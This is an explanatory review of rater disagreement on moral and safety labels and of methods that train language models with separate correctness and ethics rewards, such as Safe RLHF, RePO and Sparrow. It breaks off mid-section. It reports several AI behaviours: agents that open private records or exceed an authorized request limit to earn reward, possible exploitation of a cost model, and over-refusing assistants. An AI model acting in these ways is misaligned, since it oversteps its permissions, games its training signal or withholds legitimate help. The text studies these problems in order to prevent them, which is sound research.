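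How much raters agree on moral questions depends on exactly what researchers ask. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave three annotators 100 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Agreement (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.92 on which action would benefit the person described, and 0.71 on whether that person played a good, bad or neutral part. The first question is close to a factual one, while the second calls for moral judgment, which may explain the difference. The researchers used the benefit labels as their ground truth, a sensible choice given the higher agreement.

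In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in comparisons of chatbot responses. Seven people judged 21 pairs of answers, chosen mostly because judge models had disagreed about them. Any two people agreed 93% of the time on specific attributes, but only 58% of the time on which answer was better. The 58% is low partly because of how the researchers chose the pairs, but that makes the high agreement on attributes more striking.

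The same happened with judge models on a much larger scale. Nineteen of them compared two home workout plans and split 8 to 11 on which was better, although all 19 found the second plan more specific. Cao and colleagues also found that when two judges gave no conflicting answers on at least 20 attributes, they still picked different winners 14.5% of the time. So some disagreement about quality comes from giving the same attributes different weight.

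Safety ratings also vary between people, and to some extent between groups. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the US rate the same 350 conversations, in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. After removing 19 careless raters, they had 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most datasets. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

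The researchers balanced recruitment across age and ethnic groups so that they could compare the groups. Latino raters agreed with one another most by one measure, but white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least by two others. These rankings are not very reliable because they depend on the measure used and each ethnic group had only 13 to 25 members.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the dataset in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. They describe a conversation in which a user insists that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replies warmly about the wonders of nature and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with college degrees labelled this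 unsafe as possible medical advice, while those with a high school education or less labelled it safe.

The largest gap was between the majority of public raters and Google's own safety experts, who disagreed on 34% of the conversations. The experts said unsafe and the majority said safe in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The experts write the rating guidelines, so they may notice violations that ordinary people miss, or they may be stricter than the people the policy is supposed to protect.

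In DICES, a conversation counted as unsafe if a rater answered yes to any of 16 questions, one of which asked about misinformation. A false statement alone could therefore make a conversation count as unsafe. Some of the disagreement about "safety", including the flat-Earth case, is at least partly about how a chatbot should treat factual errors.

People do not always agree less about ethics than about correctness. *LoCar* (2026), an evaluation of assistants for cars, reports substantial to near-perfect agreement on safety-related items such as how the assistant handled a harmful question, and lower agreement on conciseness and on whether the assistant asked for clarification well. Similarly, Cao and colleagues found that judge models that had picked different winners agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful, but only 64.2% on which was more factually accurate and 66.0%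 on which had the more correct final answer. These percentages include only comparisons where each judge's answer stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped, so they leave out many of the doubtful cases.

Agreement on correctness can be poor even when the subject is technical. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, raters agreed least about factual errors, with an AC1 of 0.64, and most about refusals, with 0.94. A refusal is easy to see, whereas checking a fact takes work. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.54 between its human annotators across all the qualities they rated. Agreement on the average quality was lower than this, because pooling the qualities inflates the figure.

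Agreement between raters seems to depend more on how specific the question is than on whether it is moral. Two raters will probably agree on whether an agent opened a private database. They are less likely to agree on whether opening it was acceptable, or on whether a long summary covers "the important points". Developers can raise agreement on an ethics score by breaking it into specific questions, but people may then disagree about how much each answer should count.

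Two raters can also rank responses alike and still differ in strictness. On the Brazilian essays, which are scored out of 1,000, Sunkavalli found that the most lenient judge model averaged 30 points above the human average and the strictest 189 below it, although all 12 models correlated about equally well with the human scores. Constant strictness does no harm in group-relative training, because subtracting the group's mean removes it, but it matters a great deal when a score has to pass a threshold. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under the human scores but failed under one strict judge.

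### Slips, ambiguous rules and differing values

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement in safety ratings, each of which calls for a different response.

Some disagreements arise because a rater misread the item or misunderstood the task. In DICES, for example, raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply, but some labelled a conversation unsafe because the user had said something vile, even though the chatbot had responded properly. Taking the majority label from several raters can correct such mistakes. If each rater is wrong on 10% of items, independently of the others, the majority of three is wrong on 2.8% and the majority of five on 0.9%.

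This calculation fails when raters make the same mistake. If most of them mistakenly think they should judge the whole conversation, a larger panel will be confidently wrong. Clearer instructions would fix this. Panels of judge models are especially prone to shared errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took the most confident errors of one classifier and checked how other judge models had scored the same items. The other models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

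Raters also disagree when a rule can reasonably be read in more than one way. A ban on offensive language, for example, leaves open whether a history lesson may quote it. Some DICES raters thought a chatbot should openly reject a hateful remark, and marked it down for changing the subject. Others objected when it asked a follow-up question that invited the user to continue. The experts counted both kinds of reply as safe, but the policy had not settled either point. If 60% of raters read a rule one way and 40% the other, hiring more raters will only give a more precise estimate of the split. To resolve the disagreement, someone has to decide what the rule means and rewrite it.

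The remaining disagreements come from differing values. Two raters can fully understand the rule and the response and still disagree about whether the response is acceptable, as a utilitarian and a Kantian might about the use of the pharmacists' private records. A company can, and often must, impose a policy and instruct both raters to follow it, but their agreement then shows only that they followed instructions. Averaging their scores is no better, because it treats an objection as a measurement error.

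The boundaries between the causes of disagreement are not sharp, because clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between values, as Oesterling and colleagues point out. One practical way to tell the causes apart is still to give a rater the same item twice, as the drug discovery evaluation did with five questions. A rater who changes their answer probably made a mistake or was never sure, while one who gives the same unpopular answer both times more likely has a reason for it.

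Oesterling and colleagues use a more elaborate method that infers each rater's rules from their labels. A language model lists the relevant features of each conversation, such as "user asks for advice" or "model changes the subject". A simple program then finds combinations of features that predict when a particular rater says "unsafe". Comparing these rules with those inferred from the experts' labels showed which raters were judging the user instead of the chatbot. In tests on five judge models, the inferred rules correctly predicted 71% to 83% of the models' labels, so they are better for suggesting possible causes of disagreement than for proving them.

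Slips seem to cause a minority of disagreements. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets of pairwise preferences, MultiPref and a version of HelpSteer2 with its discarded samples restored. Raters had clearly conflicting preferences on 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref. The researchers sorted samples of these conflicts by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length played a part in 44% of the sampled conflicts in HelpSteer2 and 38% in MultiPref, and unclear prompts in about a fifth in both. Mistakes in the responses, which some raters may have missed or minded less, played a part in 24% and 14%. Three of the researchers independently sorted 50 examples from each dataset and reached a kappa of just under 0.6, so the percentages are approximate. MultiPref also had many conflicts about refusals, including cases where both responses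 refused and raters disagreed about which refused better.

These findings cast doubt on the standard practice of removing raters who often disagree with the rest, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer2. This removes careless raters, but when applied to an ethics score it also removes people with minority views. It can even make a correctness score less accurate, because where most raters trust an authoritative tone, a rater who looks things up will often be outvoted and may therefore look unreliable.

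### Combining raters' judgments

Most developers combine raters' labels by majority vote. This is simple and works well enough when there is a right answer and raters make mistakes independently. But a 51 to 49 vote and a unanimous one produce the same label, so a reward model trained on such labels learns to predict both with equal confidence.

Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by training a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined scores. The average gap it predicted between two responses was 1.57 points when raters had agreed on a winner, 0.86 when they had agreed on a tie, and 1.34 when they had strongly favoured opposite responses. The reward model thus scored responses almost as far apart when raters disagreed strongly as when they agreed on a winner. Training a language model on its scores would teach one side's preference as though everybody shared it.

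Developers can instead keep the distribution of votes. Suppose ten raters score the acceptability of each response from 0 to 4. A response that all ten rate 2 is mediocre, while one that five rate 0 and five rate 4 is controversial. Both average 2, so a developer who wants to treat them differently has to record the spread as well.

Keeping every vote in the training data is not enough for a reward model to detect disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on all the individual votes and tested whether it could distinguish pairs of responses that raters disagreed about from pairs they agreed about. The model scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2, on a scale where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect result is 1. It produces one number per response, and a small gap between two numbers can mean either that raters disagreed or that they all found the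 responses equally good.

They then trained a reward model to predict both an average and a variance for each response. It scored 0.62 and 0.58 at detecting controversial responses, and it predicted which response people preferred as well as the ordinary model did. A version that predicted the share of raters giving each score reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2, with slightly lower accuracy on preferences. Although this ability to detect controversy is modest, developers could use it to leave disputed responses out of training or send them to people for review.

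A distribution still doesn't show who objected. If four raters in ten reject response B, they might be careless, or they might be the only pharmacists on the panel. Modelling groups of raters separately can reveal the difference. Oesterling and colleagues inferred a set of rules from the majority vote within each demographic group in DICES and compared it with the rules for the whole panel. Most groups had rules of their own that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Training a model on the majority's labels leaves out these objections.

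They suggest adding the groups' rules to the majority's, so that a response counts as unsafe if any group's rules flag it. This protects minorities from harm that others overlook. But the added rules can only make a verdict stricter, so a group that finds the majority too cautious can't make it more lenient. Each added group makes more responses count as unsafe, and a model trained on the result would probably refuse more harmless requests. Demographic groups are also crude stand-ins for values, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, many millennials would have been happy with the reply about Mount Everest.

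Scoring correctness and ethics separately lets developers handle disagreement between raters differently for each, which a single combined score doesn't allow. If raters disagree about whether an address is right, someone can look it up and disregard the vote. There may be nothing to look up when they disagree about whether an agent should have used private records, so it's worth keeping a record of how they split.

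## Separate reward models for separate qualities

Developers who have separate labels for correctness and ethics can train a reward model on each set, so that every response gets two scores during training. Researchers have tried versions of this since at least 2022. Most versions separated helpfulness from harmlessness, which only roughly match correctness and ethical quality.

### Sparrow, Constitutional AI and Llama 2

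*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind trained Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web for evidence, with two reward models. Raters chose the best of several replies, and these choices trained a preference model. In a separate task, they received a single rule, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening", tried to get the chatbot to break it, and reported whether it had. These reports trained a rule model to estimate the probability that the chatbot had broken a given rule. Reinforcement learning then used the sum of the two models' scores, after rescaling them to a comparable range.

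The two scores didn't exactly separate correctness from ethics, since some of the rules required the chatbot to stay on topic or avoid repeating itself, but the results still showed why a second score can be necessary. Training on the preference score alone made the replies more popular, but the chatbot broke more rules when people tried to provoke it. Adding the rule score reduced violations, and the final version broke the rule in 8% of such conversations. Many of the people who chose the best reply had never done the rule task, so they could pick a rule-breaking reply without noticing. This is a drawback of giving the two judgments to different people, though it matters less when a second score covers the rules.

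Specific rules also made raters more consistent and the rule model more accurate. When two raters independently judged the same conversations, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance) was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule, compared with 0.37 on whether it had said anything harmful in general. Given one violating conversation and one clean one, the rule model scored the violating one as worse 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model trained to detect harm in general.

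Neither score detected a bias that appears only across many responses. After reinforcement learning, Sparrow relied slightly more on gender stereotypes when working out whom a pronoun referred to. Its bias score rose from 0.06 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 is unbiased and 1 is always stereotyped. Each answer could look acceptable by itself, so an ethics score for single responses would not have shown the pattern.

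In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), people compared responses for helpfulness, while a language model compared responses to harmful prompts using a short list of written principles. Crowdworkers in Anthropic's earlier project had rewarded evasive replies, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects. A written list is also much easier to inspect and change than tens of thousands of individual labels. But Anthropic then trained a single preference model on both sets of comparisons, so a low score could mean that a response was unhelpful, harmful or both.

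*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Their training data overlapped. The helpfulness model learned partly from safety comparisons, and about 10% of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness. The safety model also learned from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset, where the audit described earlier found few acceptable responses.

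Meta used the safety score for prompts it had tagged as risky and for any response with a safety score below 0.15. It used the helpfulness score for everything else, so only one of the two models determined the reward for each response. As with scoring by prompt, the reward for response B in the contact list example would normally depend only on its helpfulness score.

### How Safe RLHF collects its labels

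Safe RLHF, a method from Peking University (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), keeps the two scores separate for longer. Raters first checked each answer, together with its question, against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violations, self-harm and "non-violent unethical behavior" such as lying and cheating. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Raters then ranked pairs of answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

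One example question is how to become a serial killer. An organised answer with practical advice ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. As with the instructions for breaking into a phone, the helpfulness ranking excludes moral judgment.

Raters needed training to judge the qualities separately. Early discussions with the annotation firm suggested that raters might have trouble understanding "artificially decoupled preference dimensions", so the researchers wrote two guides with examples. They also tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 whose answers matched theirs at least 90% of the time.

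To test whether the separation was worthwhile, Dai and colleagues had raters give a single overall preference between responses from the first round of training. Raters agreed with one another 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. The researchers also checked at least 10% of each batch themselves. They normally required raters to agree with them 90% of the time, but agreement on the overall preferences fell below 80%.

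Asking about each quality separately improves agreement between raters, but only modestly. If each choice was between two responses and each response won about half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and the kappas would be roughly 0.38 for helpfulness, 0.33 for safety and 0.23 for overall preference. All three are below the range usually called moderate. Separate questions seem to remove disagreement about how to trade helpfulness against harm, but raters can still disagree about each quality.

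### The reward model and the cost model

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, whose score is higher for more harmful responses. The same formula won't quite work for the cost model, because it fixes only the gaps between scores. Developers who want to set a limit on cost need to know which costs count as unsafe, so Dai and colleagues added the safe-or-unsafe labels to the training penalty:

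$$-\log\sigma(C_{\text{worse}}-C_{\text{better}})-\log\sigma(s_{\text{worse}}C_{\text{worse}})-\log\sigma(s_{\text{better}}C_{\text{better}})$$

Here $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, $C$ is the cost of a response, and $s$ is +1 if raters labelled the response unsafe and −1 if they labelled it safe. The first term is the usual penalty for ranking the pair wrongly. The other two compare each response with an imaginary one on the boundary between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. An unsafe response should have a positive cost and a safe one a negative cost.

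Suppose the more harmful response is unsafe and the other is safe. With costs of 2 and −1, the ranking penalty is 0.05 and the label penalties are 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. With costs of 4 and 1, the ranking penalty is still 0.05, but the safe response's label penalty rises to 1.31 because its cost is now positive, and the total rises to 1.38. Training therefore lowers the costs until zero separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

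The added terms made the cost model much more accurate. A cost model trained only on rankings predicted 69.5% of the raters' harmlessness preferences and 55.4% of their safety labels. Its costs for safe and unsafe responses overlapped so much that moving the boundary would not have helped. The first round's cost model, which was also trained on the labels, predicted 74.5% of the preferences and 95.6% of the safety labels. The labels improved its predictions of preferences too, presumably because they contain information about harm that rankings leave out.

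### A limit on average cost

Safe RLHF trains the language model to earn as much reward as possible while its average cost stays at or below a limit. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to apply the limit to every response, but this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they settled for the average. They enforce it with a multiplier, written $\lambda$, which sets how heavily cost counts. In effect, each response is worth

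$$R-\lambda C$$

where $R$ is its reward. A multiplier of zero ignores cost, and a large one makes cost matter more than reward.

For the contact list, let the reward be 1 for a correct list and the cost be 1 for unacceptable conduct, with 0 otherwise. (Safe RLHF's real costs can be negative, but zeros make the arithmetic easier to follow.) The value of each response then depends on the multiplier as follows:

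| Response | Reward | Cost | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, acceptable | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: correct, unacceptable | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| C: incorrect, acceptable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: incorrect, unacceptable | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |

B is worth $1-\lambda$ and C is worth 0, so B falls below C when the multiplier $\lambda$ exceeds 1. In group-relative training, crossing that threshold would also reverse the direction of the update. With a multiplier of 0.5, the four values average 0.25, so B is above average and becomes more likely. With a multiplier of 2, they average −0.5, so B is below average and becomes less likely, while C becomes more likely despite its errors.

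The training process adjusts the multiplier itself. After each step, it compares a moving average of the cost with the limit and changes the multiplier by

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,(\text{average cost}-\text{limit})$$

where $\alpha$ is a small constant, 0.01 in the first round. If the multiplier is 1 and the average cost is 2 above the limit, the multiplier grows by about 2% in one step. If the cost is below the limit, the multiplier shrinks. Working with the logarithm ensures that it never becomes negative, which would reward harm.

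In a group with one response of each kind, the average cost is 0.5. If the limit is 0.1, the multiplier rises until training discourages B. As B and D become rare, the average cost drops below the limit and the multiplier starts to fall, which gives reward more weight again. A is the best response throughout. The multiplier determines what the model learns only when the model has trouble producing A and must choose between doing the task wrongly and doing it by unacceptable means.

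Someone still has to choose the limit. Dai and colleagues set it to 0 in the first round. They lowered it to −3 for the next two, so the average response had to be well on the safe side of the boundary.

### What Safe RLHF achieved

The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023 that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of their test prompts. After three rounds of training, this fell to 2.45%, according to human raters. People also preferred the final model's answers to Alpaca's for both qualities. Its lead in Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

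These results show that the whole procedure worked on this model, but much of the improvement may have come from something other than the separate reward models. For example, the researchers attacked the model themselves and added the successful prompts to the training data before the second and third rounds.

GPT-4 also judged the models and largely agreed with the human raters. The researchers had carefully separated helpfulness from harmlessness in training, but GPT-4's verdicts on harmlessness partly mixed them again. In the prompt, the researchers told it to favour responses that followed the user's instructions, and added that a response already free of harm should "try to bring more helpful information".

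The comparison with overall preferences is a better test of separation, because both versions used responses from the first round. Training on the overall preferences made the model noticeably more helpful, but it improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of separate scores, because Safe RLHF's raters supplied two rankings and a safety label for each response, which gave its reward and cost models more information to learn from.

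Dai and colleagues also tried subtracting the cost with a fixed weight, testing seven weights from 0.01 to 100. High and low weights each improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave worse results than the adjustable multiplier. The multiplier is also a weight at any single step, so its advantage must come from changing as the model changes. Using it also means developers don't have to find a good weight by trial and error.

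Safe RLHF scored single question-and-answer pairs, not the actions of agents. A cost model that saw only the finished list would give A and B the same cost, so no multiplier on that cost could separate them.

### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

A limit on the average cost lets very safe responses make up for harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". It gives the example of a model with two responses, whose costs are −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of 0, although the second response is unsafe.

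It also happens in practice. Peng and colleagues took a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with a limit on average cost did not make it safer. This follows from the formula, since the multiplier does not rise when the average is below the limit.

Their remedy is to replace every negative cost with zero before averaging. The costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the safe response no longer offsets the harmful one. In each batch, safe responses are trained only for reward, and unsafe ones for both reward and lower cost. The penalty can grow during training, up to a maximum, but it never shrinks. Peng and colleagues call the method RePO and compared it with Safe RLHF on two small models:

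| Starting model | Training | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% | |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 41.6% | 22.0% | |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

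The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca had an average cost of −12.5, far below the boundary, yet more than 9% of its responses were unsafe according to the same cost model. RePO did better on every measure in the table. GPT-4's judgments are stronger evidence than the cost model's scores, because the cost model also supplied the training signal, and training may have rewarded responses that it wrongly scored as safe. GPT-4 judged responses to mostly different prompts, so the large gap between the two safety columns doesn't necessarily mean that the models learned to exploit the cost model.

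The same problem occurs in robotics. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examined simulated control tasks in which training limits the average cost of an attempt. In three navigation tasks, the worst 10% of attempts had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times that limit. At the upper end, the policy must also have exceeded the limit on average, because the worst tenth of attempts can't average more than ten times the overall average when no attempt has a negative cost. The lower figures are compatible with a policy that stays within the average limit and would pass an ordinary safety check.

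Several later methods try to make the limit more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and proposes a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. This reduces uncertainty about the average, but even a model that is certain to meet an average limit can produce harmful responses.

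Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to the cost model as well as the multiplier. They argue that rankings can distort the costs of safe responses. When raters compare two harmless answers, they must still rank one as more harmful, which raises its cost, possibly above zero. Five responses yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so Pandit and colleagues expect the rankings to outweigh the labels.

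Safe RLHF's published formula weakens this counting argument, because every comparison adds two label terms, so the rankings never outnumber the labels. The rankings and labels also don't necessarily conflict, because a cost model can rank five safe answers in order and still give all of them negative costs. But Safe RLHF's cost models did make mistakes, with an accuracy on safety labels of 95.6% in the first round and about 85% in the next two.

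Pandit and colleagues also give examples in which the cost model seems to react to words instead of meaning. One response advised a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. Another refused to help someone obtain government data, calling the idea "dangerous and unethical". Safe RLHF's cost model marked both as unsafe. A few chosen examples can't show how common such errors are, but penalizing refusals that give reasons would teach a model to refuse without giving any. RePO could make these errors more harmful because it penalizes every response with a positive cost, including safe responses that the cost model has scored incorrectly.

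Their own cost model is a classifier trained on safe and unsafe labels, without rankings, and it gives scores from 0 to 1. They also replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above the limit. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model's responses in about 60% of comparisons with existing methods. However, when Dai and colleagues had earlier used a safety classifier as the source of costs, it reduced harm much less than their combined model did. A classifier's scores may give little information about which of two unsafe responses is worse, and a model that produces mostly unsafe responses needs that information to improve. The two results came from different classifiers and training data, so they don't show which kind of cost model is better.

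The fixed penalty still limits only the average cost, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge. The score's range reduces safety compensation because no response can cost less than 0, so a very safe one has no negative cost to offset a harmful one. If the limit on the average is 0.05, at most 10% of responses can cost 0.5 or more. The method's guarantee is less useful in practice because, if rewards range from 0 to 10, keeping the average cost within 0.01 of the limit requires a penalty weight of at least 1,000, and the researchers used a moderate weight. The guarantee also applies only to the classifier's scores, so it can't cover harm that the classifier misses.

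A newer method compares all the harm scores instead of averaging them. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) sort the scores of the trained model's responses from lowest to highest, do the same for the original model, and measure how much lower the trained model's scores are at each position. They report that this made responses less harmful than Safe RLHF did, with similar helpfulness.

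The formula counts improvements but ignores deteriorations, so it can still allow safety compensation. If the costs change from −2 and 1 to −10 and 5, the safe response has improved by 8 and the harmful one has worsened by 4, but the formula counts only the 8. The method lets developers reduce this risk by giving more weight to the most harmful positions.

### When a correct answer makes things worse

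Subtracting cost from reward gives a correct answer the same credit whether or not the conduct was acceptable. In the contact list table, D therefore scores lower than B at every setting of the multiplier. This is reasonable if B and D involve the same wrongdoing and B produced a useful list. It is much less reasonable for instructions on breaking into a neighbour's phone, because instructions that work do more harm than ones that fail.

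*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses a different order. It ranks safe and helpful responses first, followed by safe but unhelpful ones, unsafe and unhelpful ones, and finally unsafe but helpful ones. For the contact list, that order is A, C, D, B. The right order depends on whether success adds to the harm, so developers may need different orders for different tasks.

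Zhang, Torr and colleagues also avoid the expense of a separate safety reward model, which needs many unsafe responses from the model being trained. Annotation for Safe RLHF cost about $70,000, and its training equipment another $120,000. Their method instead combines a helpfulness preference and two safety labels into a target for each pair of responses, and trains the language model directly on these targets.

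They compared this with pooling the two kinds of data and treating the more helpful or safer response in each pair as the winner. Training on pooled data gave a harmlessness score of 39.7 out of 100 on generated responses, lower than training on helpfulness data alone (62.9) or safety data alone (96.9). Their method scored 95.2 and lost little helpfulness compared with pooling. Separate labels can therefore be useful even without separate reward models, provided that training distinguishes wins on helpfulness from wins on safety.

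### Scores for parts of a response

A single score for a whole response doesn't show where the errors are. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) therefore asked raters to mark errors in the text itself. They cite earlier findings that people struggle to compare long responses with several different faults. For example, one answer may contain a false date while the other includes irrelevant material, and an overall preference doesn't identify either fault.

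In answers to factual questions, raters marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, sentences with false or unverifiable claims, and important omissions. A separate reward model learned to detect each type of error. The relevance model scored each phrase, the factual model scored each sentence, and the completeness model scored the whole answer. Training could then discourage a false sentence without discouraging the accurate ones around it.

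Models trained with separate reward models made fewer factual and relevance errors than models trained on overall preferences. The relevance model favoured short answers while the completeness model favoured long ones, so the researchers could make answers shorter or longer by changing the weights. In another experiment, scoring toxicity after each sentence reduced it more than scoring the complete response once.

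The same idea could help with agents. Group-relative training gives every token in response B the same advantage, including the steps where the agent carefully checked the addresses. If raters marked the step where it opened the private records, the ethics penalty could apply there, and the useful steps could keep their credit for correctness. But raters would need to read the log closely, which takes longer than giving an overall verdict.

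### One model with several outputs

Two reward models take up twice as much memory as one, and both must be trained to process responses. A more efficient design is a single model whose last layer outputs a separate number for each quality. Researchers call these outputs heads. Reward models trained on HelpSteer2 can predict its five ratings this way, and ArmoRM, a reward model released in 2024, predicts 19, including correctness, honesty and safety. Another part of ArmoRM uses the prompt to set how much each rating counts.

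Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, trained one small model to score politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, then used the average of the four scores for group-relative training. The smallest language model's safety score rose from 0.42 to 0.70, and its other three scores rose too. They used the same reward model for training and testing, so the higher scores do not establish that people would have found the responses better.

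Keeping the four scores visible lets developers see which one changed the average. But the heads share almost all of the model's parameters, and training one head alters features that the others use. This helps when two qualities depend on the same understanding of the text. It can also cause one quality to affect the score for another, much as the halo effect does in human raters.

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, tested joint training on a model that reads images as well as text. They compared three designs by how often each picked the better of two responses, counting only pairs whose labelled scores differed by at least 2 points:

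| Design | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | | | 79.1% |
| Two heads, frozen before training a final score | 92.6% | 87.9% | 85.5% |
| Two heads and the combination, trained together | 94.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

Joint training did best on all three measures. Wen and colleagues also argue theoretically that it should have lower error than the other two designs, because each part of the model learns from more information. Their experiment supports joint training over training in stages. But the two heads shared a model in both of those designs, so the experiment doesn't show whether two completely separate reward models would do better or worse.

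It also can't rule out leakage. GPT-4o labelled every response for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and if one rating influenced the other, a reward model would gain accuracy by reproducing that error. HelpSteer2 has a similar problem because its helpfulness and correctness ratings are closely correlated. Two heads trained on those labels will produce nearly the same score, whatever the model's architecture.

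Developers can limit leakage during training by having the reward models share only some of their layers. Sparrow's preference and rule models shared the lower 64 layers, which stayed fixed, and each had its own version of the top 16. Training one model therefore could not change the other, although both still depended on the features from the shared layers.

A more direct check is to change one quality while keeping the other constant. A developer could give the reward model the same accurate list of pharmacists twice, once with a log of public searches and once with a log that shows the agent opening private records. Only the ethics score should fall in the second case. If the correctness score also falls, the correctness head has learned to respond to misconduct.

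## Ways of combining two scores into one training signal

Developers can use separate labels and reward models for correctness and ethics and still lose the distinction when they combine the scores. Each update makes a response more or less likely by some amount, so the algorithm needs a single positive or negative number. Almost every method therefore merges the two scores before the update. The way it merges them determines what the model learns from a response that scores well on one and badly on the other.

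### The four responses under five rules

In the contact list example, response A was correct and acceptable, B was correct but used private records, C was acceptable but wrong, and D failed on both counts. The table shows their combined scores under five simple rules, with the group-relative advantages in brackets:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 2 (+1.41) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 0 (−1.41) |
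| Multiply the scores | 1 (+1.73) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Ethics, plus correctness if acceptable | 2 (+1.51) | 0 (−0.90) | 1 (+0.30) | 0 (−0.90) |
| Correctness, plus ethics if correct | 2 (+1.51) | 1 (+0.30) | 0 (−0.90) | 0 (−0.90) |
| Rank by ethics, then by correctness | 3 (+1.34) | 1 (−0.45) | 2 (+0.45) | 0 (−1.34) |

All five rules rank A first, but they treat B and C very differently. Adding the scores gives the privacy violation and the honest failure the same total, and the model learns nothing from either. Multiplying the scores discourages B, C and D equally, so an agent that respected privacy but got the list wrong fares no better than one that failed at both.

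The third and fourth rules are gates, which give one score only if the other has passed a threshold. A gate on ethics discourages B, while a gate on correctness reinforces it. Ranking by ethics first gives the order A, C, B, D. When scores are only 0 or 1, a weighted sum that counts ethics double produces the same numbers, so putting ethics first requires a separate method only if scores can fall between 0 and 1.

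The results also depend on which responses the model samples. Suppose all four responses use private records and two get the list right, so the group is B, B, D, D. Every response has the same ethics score, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. Adding the scores or ranking by ethics first then gives each B an advantage of +1, which reinforces misconduct that produces a correct list. Multiplication and the ethics gate do much better here because they give all four responses 0, so the model learns nothing from the group.

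### Weighted sums and fixed penalties

The usual approach is a weighted sum, such as subtracting a fixed penalty for misconduct. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested such a penalty on agents whose tasks resemble the contact list. In one task, the agent had to complete jobs using an outside service, to which it was authorized to send only a limited number of requests. The instructions stated the limit, but nothing stopped the agent from exceeding it. Exceeding it got more real work done, so the best rule-breaking run earned more reward than any compliant one.

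The penalty has to be larger than that difference in reward. If private records would yield a complete list worth 1.0 and public sources only a partial one worth 0.7, a penalty of 0.2 leaves the violation more profitable, while a penalty of 0.4 makes honest work the best choice. Shen used a penalty of 1 and trained a model with 4 billion parameters:

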